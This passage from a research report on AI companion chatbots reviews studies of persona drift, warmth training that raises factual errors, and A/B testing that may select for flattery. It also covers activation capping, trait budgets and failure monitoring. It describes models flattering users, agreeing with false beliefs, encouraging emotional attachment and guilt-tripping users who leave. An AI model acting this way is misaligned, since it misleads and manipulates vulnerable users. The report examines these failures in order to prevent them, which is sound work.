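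On medical questions without any added emotion or belief, the increase was 8.6 points. The paper's summary reports an increase of 10 to 30 points, but the average increase on plain questions was below 10 points in all four subjects. The summary's figure may describe particular models or conditions.

Several checks suggest that warmth caused the errors. Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, and those models did about as well as the originals or better. Warm models gave shorter answers, but controlling for length only reduced the gap from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, had a similar effect, but it was weaker and less consistent.

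These models had a fixed persona, so neither drift nor unpredictability can explain the result. Testers could have examined the exact version users would get, but ordinary tests would probably have missed the problem. The warm models refused harmful requests as often as the originals, and all but the smallest did about as well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. Errors increased most in situations companions often face, such as when someone is sad or wants reassurance about a mistaken belief.

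The effect may be avoidable. Commercial developers use more elaborate training, and could reward accuracy and warmth together or include examples of kind disagreement. But many small companies will probably use simple methods like the ones in this experiment. It is also unclear how often companion users ask factual questions while upset.

### How A/B testing can select for flattery

Chai and Meta ran A/B tests, which are randomised comparisons of two versions. A company that repeatedly keeps the version with the higher retention will tend to keep any trait that brings people back, whether or not anyone intended it. Some of those traits could make the companion less reliable.

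A simple model shows how this could build up. Suppose proposed updates vary in their effects on both retention and reliability, following bell curves centred on no change, and the company releases every update that raises retention. The average change in reliability per released update is then

Δ = ρ × σ × √(2/π) ≈ 0.8ρσ

where σ is the typical size of an update's effect on reliability, and ρ is the correlation between its effects on reliability and on retention. If ρ is zero, the released updates neither improve nor harm reliability on average. If ρ is −0.3, each one reduces it by about 0.24σ. After 20 such updates, the expected loss is 4.8σ, and there is about an 86% chance that the companion is less reliable than when it started.

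Nobody seems to have measured ρ, and it need not be negative. Users may leave when they notice that a companion has forgotten their name, so retention tests should favour better memory. But false, comforting agreement may also keep users, so A/B testing can make a companion more reliable in ways they notice and less reliable in ways they don't. Meta's companion characters became both more engaging and better at following instructions, which fits the predicted gain in reliability that users notice.

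A/B testing also has a fairly weak effect compared with training. Each decision to release or reject an update carries at most one bit of information, so 20 decisions can select one of about a million possible sequences of updates. Training on users' reactions, which Chai did, can draw on millions of conversations. In the GPT-4o incident, training made the model more flattering, and the A/B test didn't stop the release. That test used ratings, preferences and usage patterns, so it didn't measure only retention.

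*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) lists optimisation for engagement among the possible causes of harmful traits, alongside commercial incentives and short product cycles. It cites the chatbot XiaoIce as an example of a companion explicitly optimised for engagement by its developers. One trait it examines is the lack of a natural end to the relationship, which some companions make worse by saying they would be hurt if the user left. The paper presents these causal links as hypotheses for others to test.

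### Are newer models more stable?

Some current models resist pressure from emotionally attached users much better than others. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, November 2026) tested eight models that consumers could use for free in April. An AI model played four different users who grew more attached to the chatbot over up to 12 turns and kept pushing even when the chatbot resisted. Another AI model scored each reply from 0 (keeps a boundary) to 3 (actively encourages the attachment).

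| Model | Average score across all conversations | Change per turn in response to affection, under the strongest pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.14 | −0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.26 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.39 | +0.04 |
| GPT-5 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.80 | +0.15 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.82 | +0.32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.82 | +0.31 |
| Grok, older fast version | 0.99 | +0.23 |

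A model whose score rose 0.31 points per turn would go from keeping a boundary to mildly encouraging the attachment (a score of 2) in six or seven turns. Scores for the Claude models and GPT-5 stayed flat on average, although some of GPT-5's conversations reached 2. Models from the same company behaved similarly whatever their size, which suggests that the company's training matters more than model size. If so, developers can reduce this kind of drift.

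The ranking of the eight models is more certain than the size of the differences between them. The main scorer, Claude Sonnet 4, also played the user and might have been biased towards other Claude models, but a second scorer, GPT-5.2, ranked the models in almost the same order. The highest average was about seven times the lowest with the first scorer, but only 2.4 times with the second. They also disagreed on 10 of 24 comparisons of how a particular kind of pressure affected a model.

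A rising score doesn't prove that the model's persona changed, because the user's messages also became more intense. Sending one of the later messages at the start of a new conversation would help separate the two explanations. Singh and colleagues tested general-purpose models without a companion's persona or months of memory, so their results don't show that a companion built on a stable model would be equally stable.

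*ContextEcho* (May 2026) found marked persona drift in 17 of 23 leading models during long coding sessions, mostly in their tone and how they described themselves. Replacing the long history with a summary didn't reliably reset the persona. The earlier finding that coding keeps models stable came from conversations of at most 15 turns, so it may not hold over a working day.

Companies might also stabilise their companions to avoid losing customers. OpenAI started to withdraw the flattering update within four days, and Replika's users discussed refunds much more often after its persona changed in 2023. But there seem to be no published figures for what erratic behaviour has cost a company. Customers also leave only over faults they notice. The users who tried the flattering GPT-4o liked it, and someone who gets a kind but wrong answer to a medical question may never find out it was wrong.

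## Can a companion vary within fixed limits?

A company that wants variety without drift could use bounded variation, which means deciding in advance what may change, testing those changes, and blocking all others. This suits the fiction writers, who wanted surprise in how a character acts but not in who the character is. Researchers have built several of the necessary parts, but nobody seems to have combined them and tested the result on customers.

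### A fixed character with free conversation

The simplest approach is to write down who the companion is and leave the conversation open. *Mikasa* (Ueno, 2026) describes one such companion, a fictional stage actor in his forties. Mikasa's age, occupation, values and manner stay the same whatever the user asks for, and so does the relationship. Ueno calls it a partnership, which doesn't have to be romantic or exclusive. The idea comes from Japanese *oshi* culture, in which fans support a performer or character for years without expecting intimacy in return.

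The occupation supplies much of the variety. An actor can talk about rehearsals, performances and creative problems, so new topics come up without a change of character. Ueno contrasts this with Valentine, a character in xAI's Grok, whose background often jumps from one world landmark to another for no reason in the story. Though superficial, this variation may weaken the impression that the character has a life of his own.

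The evidence for the design is thin. Ueno surveyed eight students about AI partners in general, and four chose natural conversation as the most important quality, while none chose character traits. Ueno suggests that a consistent character makes conversation feel natural without users noticing why. This may be true, but almost any survey answer would have been consistent with it. Five of the eight thought people prefer general-purpose chatbots because users can define the relationship themselves, which Mikasa doesn't let them do.

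Ueno also talked to the character daily for six months and reports no signs of fatigue. For much of that time, Ueno used custom instructions in general-purpose chatbots, because the app is more recent. Someone who designed a character is also less likely than a customer to tire of it.

The main weakness for oversight is that the design fixes the companion's instructions but not its behaviour. In Reani and colleagues' tests, two of three models lost most of their assigned sarcasm within 100 turns. Overseers can use the written core to recognise a fault, but something else has to keep the companion's behaviour consistent with it.

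### A budget for surprises

A company could also limit how often surprises happen. Rahman, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LikeBench*, used numerical budgets of this kind in a benchmark that measures how well chatbots adapt to different people. Five models each talked to 50 simulated users, over ten sessions of five turns. Another model wrote a hidden agenda for every session, following one of two sets of instructions:

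| Simulated user | Sessions with a surprise | Further limits |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | At most about 20% | Only a minor twist, which never contradicts earlier facts |
| Unpredictable | 50–70% | At most one substantial surprise per session, which never contradicts established facts |

These budgets govern the simulated users' sessions, and Rahman and colleagues did not test them as safeguards for companions. Their results show how well chatbots cope with unpredictable users. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 did about equally well with both types of user, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse with the unpredictable ones. The results don't show whether people would like a companion that surprised them equally often.

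The format could still be useful. Under the stricter budget, a companion could introduce a twist in at most two of every ten sessions. The software would have to count the twists, because if each session had a 20% chance of one, about 32% of users would get three or more in ten sessions. A counter prevents this but makes the companion more predictable, since a user who has had two twists early can be sure the remaining sessions will have none. Allowing 20 twists in every 100 sessions would make the pattern harder to spot.

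A budget limits how often surprises happen but does little to restrict what they are. A companion that insulted its user in one session out of ten would stay well within the 20% limit without contradicting any facts. The company therefore also needs a list of the surprises it permits.

### Traits that the user adjusts

Users could instead decide how much a companion varies. In *From Fixed to Flexible* (Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 60 people used a chatbot with eight personality sliders, each running from 1 to 5. The sliders controlled decency, profoundness, instability, vibrancy, engagement, neuroticism, serviceability (helpfulness) and subservience. The software put the chosen values into the chatbot's instructions, with a description of each level. At the lowest level of decency, for example, the chatbot could insult the user.

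Each participant talked through a stressful week, a nightmare and a problem with leading a team. They set all the sliders at the start of each conversation and could then move one after each of six turns. Afterwards, their trust in the chatbot averaged 3.85 out of 5, compared with 3.57 for AI in general before the study. The difference is statistically clear (the 95% confidence interval is 0.15 to 0.40), but it may have little to do with the sliders. People may simply trust a chatbot that has just helped them more than they trust AI in the abstract. A group using the same chatbot without sliders would have helped to show whether the sliders made a difference.

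One slider, instability, set how unpredictable the chatbot was, from calm and steady at 1 to highly erratic at 5. When asked which traits they had found noticeable or relevant, only 6, 8 and 3 of the 60 participants chose instability in the three tasks, while about 40 chose engagement in each. This suggests that people have little use for an erratic chatbot when they want help. It is weaker evidence about companionship over months, because six turns are too few for users to get bored.

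Adjusting the sliders didn't always make the chatbot predictable. One participant found it hard to imagine their combined effect, and 15 said their adjustments had little effect. Several people asked for ready-made personalities to start from. Jayasiriwardene and colleagues recommend guaranteeing engagement, decency and helpfulness by default, while leaving volatile traits such as neuroticism, instability and subservience adjustable.

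Subservience is a poor trait to let users adjust freely. At 5, the chatbot always agrees, so a user could choose the flattery that OpenAI had to withdraw from GPT-4o. A company that wanted its companion to give honest answers would have to limit that slider too.

### Limits on trait measurements

A model may not follow the instructions that sliders change. A more direct method alters the activations, the internal numbers from which researchers calculate trait scores. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, use this to give a character passing moods. Before each reply, the model reads the character's description and the user's message, then chooses an adjustment between −2 and +2 for each of five personality dimensions. The software ignores small adjustments and applies the rest:

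h_new = h + Σ α_i v_i

Here h stands for the activations, v_i is the vector for trait i, and α_i is the chosen adjustment. In one example, the character runs a food truck and gets an invitation to join a local association while the queue is growing. Without the adjustment, he replies calmly and politely. With it, he sounds frazzled and says he is swamped, but he is still interested and recognisably the same man.

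Feng and colleagues compared adjusted and unadjusted replies in 800 scenarios. The adjusted replies won 73–91% of the comparisons, depending on the model, and kept to the role about as well. This is the closest evidence here for a companion whose mood varies while its identity stays the same. But the adjusted replies gained little in depth and relevance. Each test session also had only eight scenarios, so the results don't show whether the character would stay consistent for months.

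A range of −2 to +2 sounds like a tight limit, but its effect depends heavily on the trait:

| Trait, scored from 0 to 100 | No adjustment | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 3 | 84 | 96 |
| Nervous | 13 | 46 | 97 |
| Outgoing | 45 | 85 | 98 |
| Self-interested | 8 | 13 | 21 |

The model's safety training seems to resist self-interest but not carelessness. A company would therefore need a separate limit for each trait, based on the behaviour that trait produces. Feng and colleagues warn that their method can still bring out some risky traits.

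Lu and colleagues, who mapped the assistant axis, tested a way of enforcing a limit. Their method, activation capping, sets a minimum score on the axis:

h_new = h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

where v is the direction of the axis, with a length of 1, and τ is the minimum. Suppose τ is 2. If the activations score 3, nothing happens. If they score 0.5, the software adds 1.5 units in the direction of the axis, which brings the score up to 2 and leaves everything else about the activations unchanged.

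With the best settings, capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that told the model to play a malicious character. Scores on four tests of ability, including one of emotional intelligence, did not fall. Without capping, these prompts drew harmful replies 65–89% of the time, depending on the model, so a 60% reduction would still leave about 26–35% of replies harmful.

Lu and colleagues also replayed conversations that had gone wrong. With capping, Qwen still comforted the isolated user but suggested contact with other people.

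The same limit could make a companion bland, because the best minimum was close to the ordinary assistant's average score and would push every character towards the assistant. With the limit in place, Qwen still agreed to play a broker who dealt in inside information, but it refused the user's unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives. A romantic or bad-tempered character might lose more of its personality.

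A company could instead measure its own companion's normal range and set both a minimum and a maximum around it. This would need testing, because a limit that works for keeping a model close to a harmless assistant may not work for keeping it close to a jealous boyfriend. Capping also requires access to the model's activations. Mikasa could not use it, because the app's replies come from an OpenAI model that Ueno reaches over the internet. Lu and colleagues tested only models with published weights, and call commercial use of the method an open challenge.

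### Changes approved in advance

None of these methods deals with updates, but medical regulation offers a model. In the United States, the maker of a medical device normally needs new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A 2022 law lets the maker submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. For AI software, FDA guidance asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again.

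For example, a company that makes software for reading medical scans might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners, provided the software still finds a stated share of tumours. Using it to diagnose a different disease would normally fall outside the plan.

The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. For systems that continue to learn after they go on sale, a change does not count as substantial if the provider specified it at the first assessment and included it in the technical documentation.

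Either rule can be applied to companions only by analogy. A companion sold for company or entertainment is not normally a medical device, and the AI Act does not class companions as high-risk merely because people form relationships with them. Companions also lack an agreed measure of success comparable to the share of tumours found. Without a regulator to approve the plan, the company would have to approve it itself.

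The analogy still fits planned growth, which a company can describe in advance, but not drift.

### A worked example

Suppose a company wants to sell a companion whose character is a retired ship's cook. Its rules might look like this:

| Part of the companion | Rule |
|---|---|
| Backstory, values and friendship with the user | Fixed until the company releases a new version |
| Mood | Cheerful, thoughtful, tired, nostalgic or grumpy, drawn at random each day |
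| Unannounced stories about life at sea | At most 20 in 100 days, on approved themes |
| Attention to the user | The same in every mood |
| Trait scores | Within the range recorded for that mood during testing |
| Insults, romance, guilt when the user leaves, agreement with false medical claims | Forbidden in every mood |

The rule about attention stops affection from becoming an unpredictable reward. A companion playing a grumpy cook can complain about the weather, but it can't make the user keep sending messages to get its attention.

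The company tests each mood separately. By the sampling calculation given earlier, showing that a mood fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations takes about 30,000 conversations without a failure, or 150,000 for all five moods. The test conversations include sad users, users with mistaken beliefs and users who have become attached to the companion, and many start with months of stored memories. If the grumpy mood fails, the company can remove it and keep the other four.

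The testers should also check what happens when the mood changes, since the companion still remembers yesterday's grumpy conversation when it turns cheerful. Five moods allow 20 changes. Testing each change to the same standard would take another 600,000 conversations, so the company might accept a looser limit for these changes.

**Logging.** With every reply, the software records the mood, the trait scores, and the versions of the model, instructions and memory. These records let an investigator recreate the conditions that produced a bad reply. They also make monitoring more sensitive. Suppose the companion sends a million replies a day and fails once in 10,000, giving about 100 failures a day, or 20 in each mood if the moods are equally common across users. Then a fault doubles the failure rate in the grumpy mood only:

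| What the company counts | Normal daily failures | With the fault | Alarm goes off above | Chance of an alarm on the first day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All moods together | 100 | 120 | 130 | About 17% |
| The grumpy mood alone | 20 | 40 | 33 | About 85% |

Each alarm goes off at about three standard deviations above the normal count. The extra sensitivity causes more false alarms, about one every two months across the five moods, compared with one every year and a half for the combined count.

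The company retests a mood when that mood sets off an alarm. A new model always requires a full retest. If the company adds a sixth mood, it must test that mood and the changes into and out of it, following a plan it wrote before release.

Detecting drift in one user's companion requires a different trigger, because a single user sees too few failures to reveal it. Trait scores can help, since every reply has one. If the permitted range covers 99% of the replies from testing, a user who gets 3,000 replies a month should see about 30 outside it. If drift doubles that to 60, an alarm set to go off above 46 would detect it in about 96% of cases. Among 10,000 users whose companions had not drifted, the same alarm would produce about 23 false alarms a month.

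These figures treat replies as independent, which they aren't. Lu and colleagues found that a model's position on the axis depends mostly on the user's latest message, so a month of conversations about a death could set off the alarm even if the companion was working normally. The company should compare a companion with others having similar conversations before deciding it has drifted.

The company keeps earlier versions of the companion so that users can return to them. Restoring the instructions alone may not be enough, since the agent in *Layered Mutability* kept much of its new manner when its memories remained. The company must save the memory too, but restoring an old copy would erase everything the user has said since. One solution is to store facts, such as the name of the user's sister, separately from notes that affect the companion's manner. Restoring only the old notes would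 then remove the new manner and keep the facts. That combination of old notes and new facts also needs testing.

The model is harder to keep, because a company that rents its model can't restore a version the supplier has withdrawn. It would need a contract that guarantees access for some years, or a model it can run itself.

### When permitted changes combine badly

The companion could follow all of the cook's rules and still cause harm. Suppose the user has complained about their sister, the companion is in a grumpy mood, and the day's story is about a shipmate who betrayed his family. The rules allow each of these, but together they could sound like advice to stop speaking to the sister.

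Testing every combination of settings is impossible. The eight sliders in Jayasiriwardene and colleagues' study have 5⁸, or 390,625, possible combinations, and testing each with 30,000 conversations would take almost 12 billion conversations. Software testers often cover every pair of settings instead of every full combination. The eight sliders have 700 such pairs, and each configuration covers 28 of them, so a few dozen well-chosen configurations are enough. This takes about a million conversations, but it can miss a fault that appears only when three settings are combined, like the cook's.

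Pairwise testing works best if traits mostly act separately. Feng and colleagues found some support for this. When they held the adjustment for outgoingness constant and varied compassion, the outgoingness score moved by at most 1.2 points out of 100. But their vectors for nervousness and carelessness were similar, so a limit on one may not hold if the other changes. They also measured personality, and a model with exactly the intended mixture of traits can still give dangerous advice.

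The order of moods also matters. If sending more messages sometimes brought back an affectionate mood, affection would become an unpredictable reward, even if each mood were allowed on its own. To find this pattern, testers would have to look at several weeks of use rather than single conversations.

### When users learn the range

Bounded variation might also stop being surprising. After a few months, users will know all five of the cook's moods, even though each day's mood is still chosen at random, and they may find the grumpy days tedious.

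A fixed stock of content runs out in a similar way. If the company writes 50 stories and the software picks one at random every fifth day, the user will have heard 73 stories by the end of the first year, including repeats, and the next one will have about a 23% chance of being new. If the software never repeats a story, the stock runs out after 250 days.

A language model can avoid this by writing new stories on approved themes. What the cook says should therefore stay surprising for longer than his moods do. People can know a friend's sense of humour well and still not predict the next joke. But generated stories can share a recognisable style, and users already complain about templated replies.

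There seems to be little direct evidence of how fast the effect wears off. In Rahman and colleagues' benchmark, all five models became less likeable between the third and sixth sessions, after most had improved during the first three. This decline is weak evidence of fading novelty, because the simulated users couldn't get bored and the later sessions were deliberately harder. A better test would follow real users of a companion with a fixed set of moods and record whether they still noticed and enjoyed the changes after three months.

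If the effect does wear off, the company can release new moods and themes from time to time, planning and testing each one separately. But it might respond to falling retention by widening the limits instead, for example by letting the grumpy mood become cruel.

### Who pays for the tests?

The computing needed for testing depends on the number of moods and limits, not the number of customers. If each of the 150,000 test conversations has 20 replies, the companion model must generate 3 million replies. A second model has to simulate the user and a third has to grade the results, which roughly triples the computing. For a companion that sends a million replies a day, the total equals about nine days of normal use. For a small company whose companion sends 10,000 replies a day, it equals nearly two and a half years.

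Companies would have to pay for testing again with each update. If the larger company replaced its model every month, testing would add about 30% to its computing costs. A firm with a gross margin as low as MiniMax's could hardly afford that unless it had far more traffic to spread the cost over. Companies would therefore have a reason to update less often, which many users would welcome, but security fixes might arrive later.

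Shared testing would reduce the burden on small companies. A supplier could test a base model and a standard set of moods once, and each company using them would test only what it had added. Character platforms would need something similar, because nobody can run 30,000 conversations with each of Character.AI's 18 million characters. They could set limits for the underlying model and test a sample of characters, with extra attention to the most popular ones. This gives weaker assurance about any particular character, since a character that fails may not be in the sample.

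### Competitors with looser limits

A careful company also has to compete with companies that skip the tests. Their companions can change faster, cost less and do things the cook can't, such as declare love without warning. It is unclear whether this would win customers. In Jayasiriwardene and colleagues' study, decency and helpfulness were among the traits participants most often named as relevant, and they rarely named instability, so some limits may drive away few customers.

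Serious failures are also too rare for most users to tell which of two companions is safer, so competition alone gives companies little reason to prevent them.

Companies could publish their limits, test results and failure rates so that customers could compare companies. But a company could choose easy tests or define failure narrowly, which would make a careful competitor that reported more failures look worse. The comparison would be fair only if an outside body set the tests and checked the results.

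App stores could make retesting after an update a condition of sale, and legislators could require it. The California and Oregon companion acts don't, so a company that retests voluntarily bears a cost its competitors can avoid. A common rule would remove that disadvantage among the companies that follow it. It would work less well for companions that people run on their own computers, where users can remove any limit they dislike.
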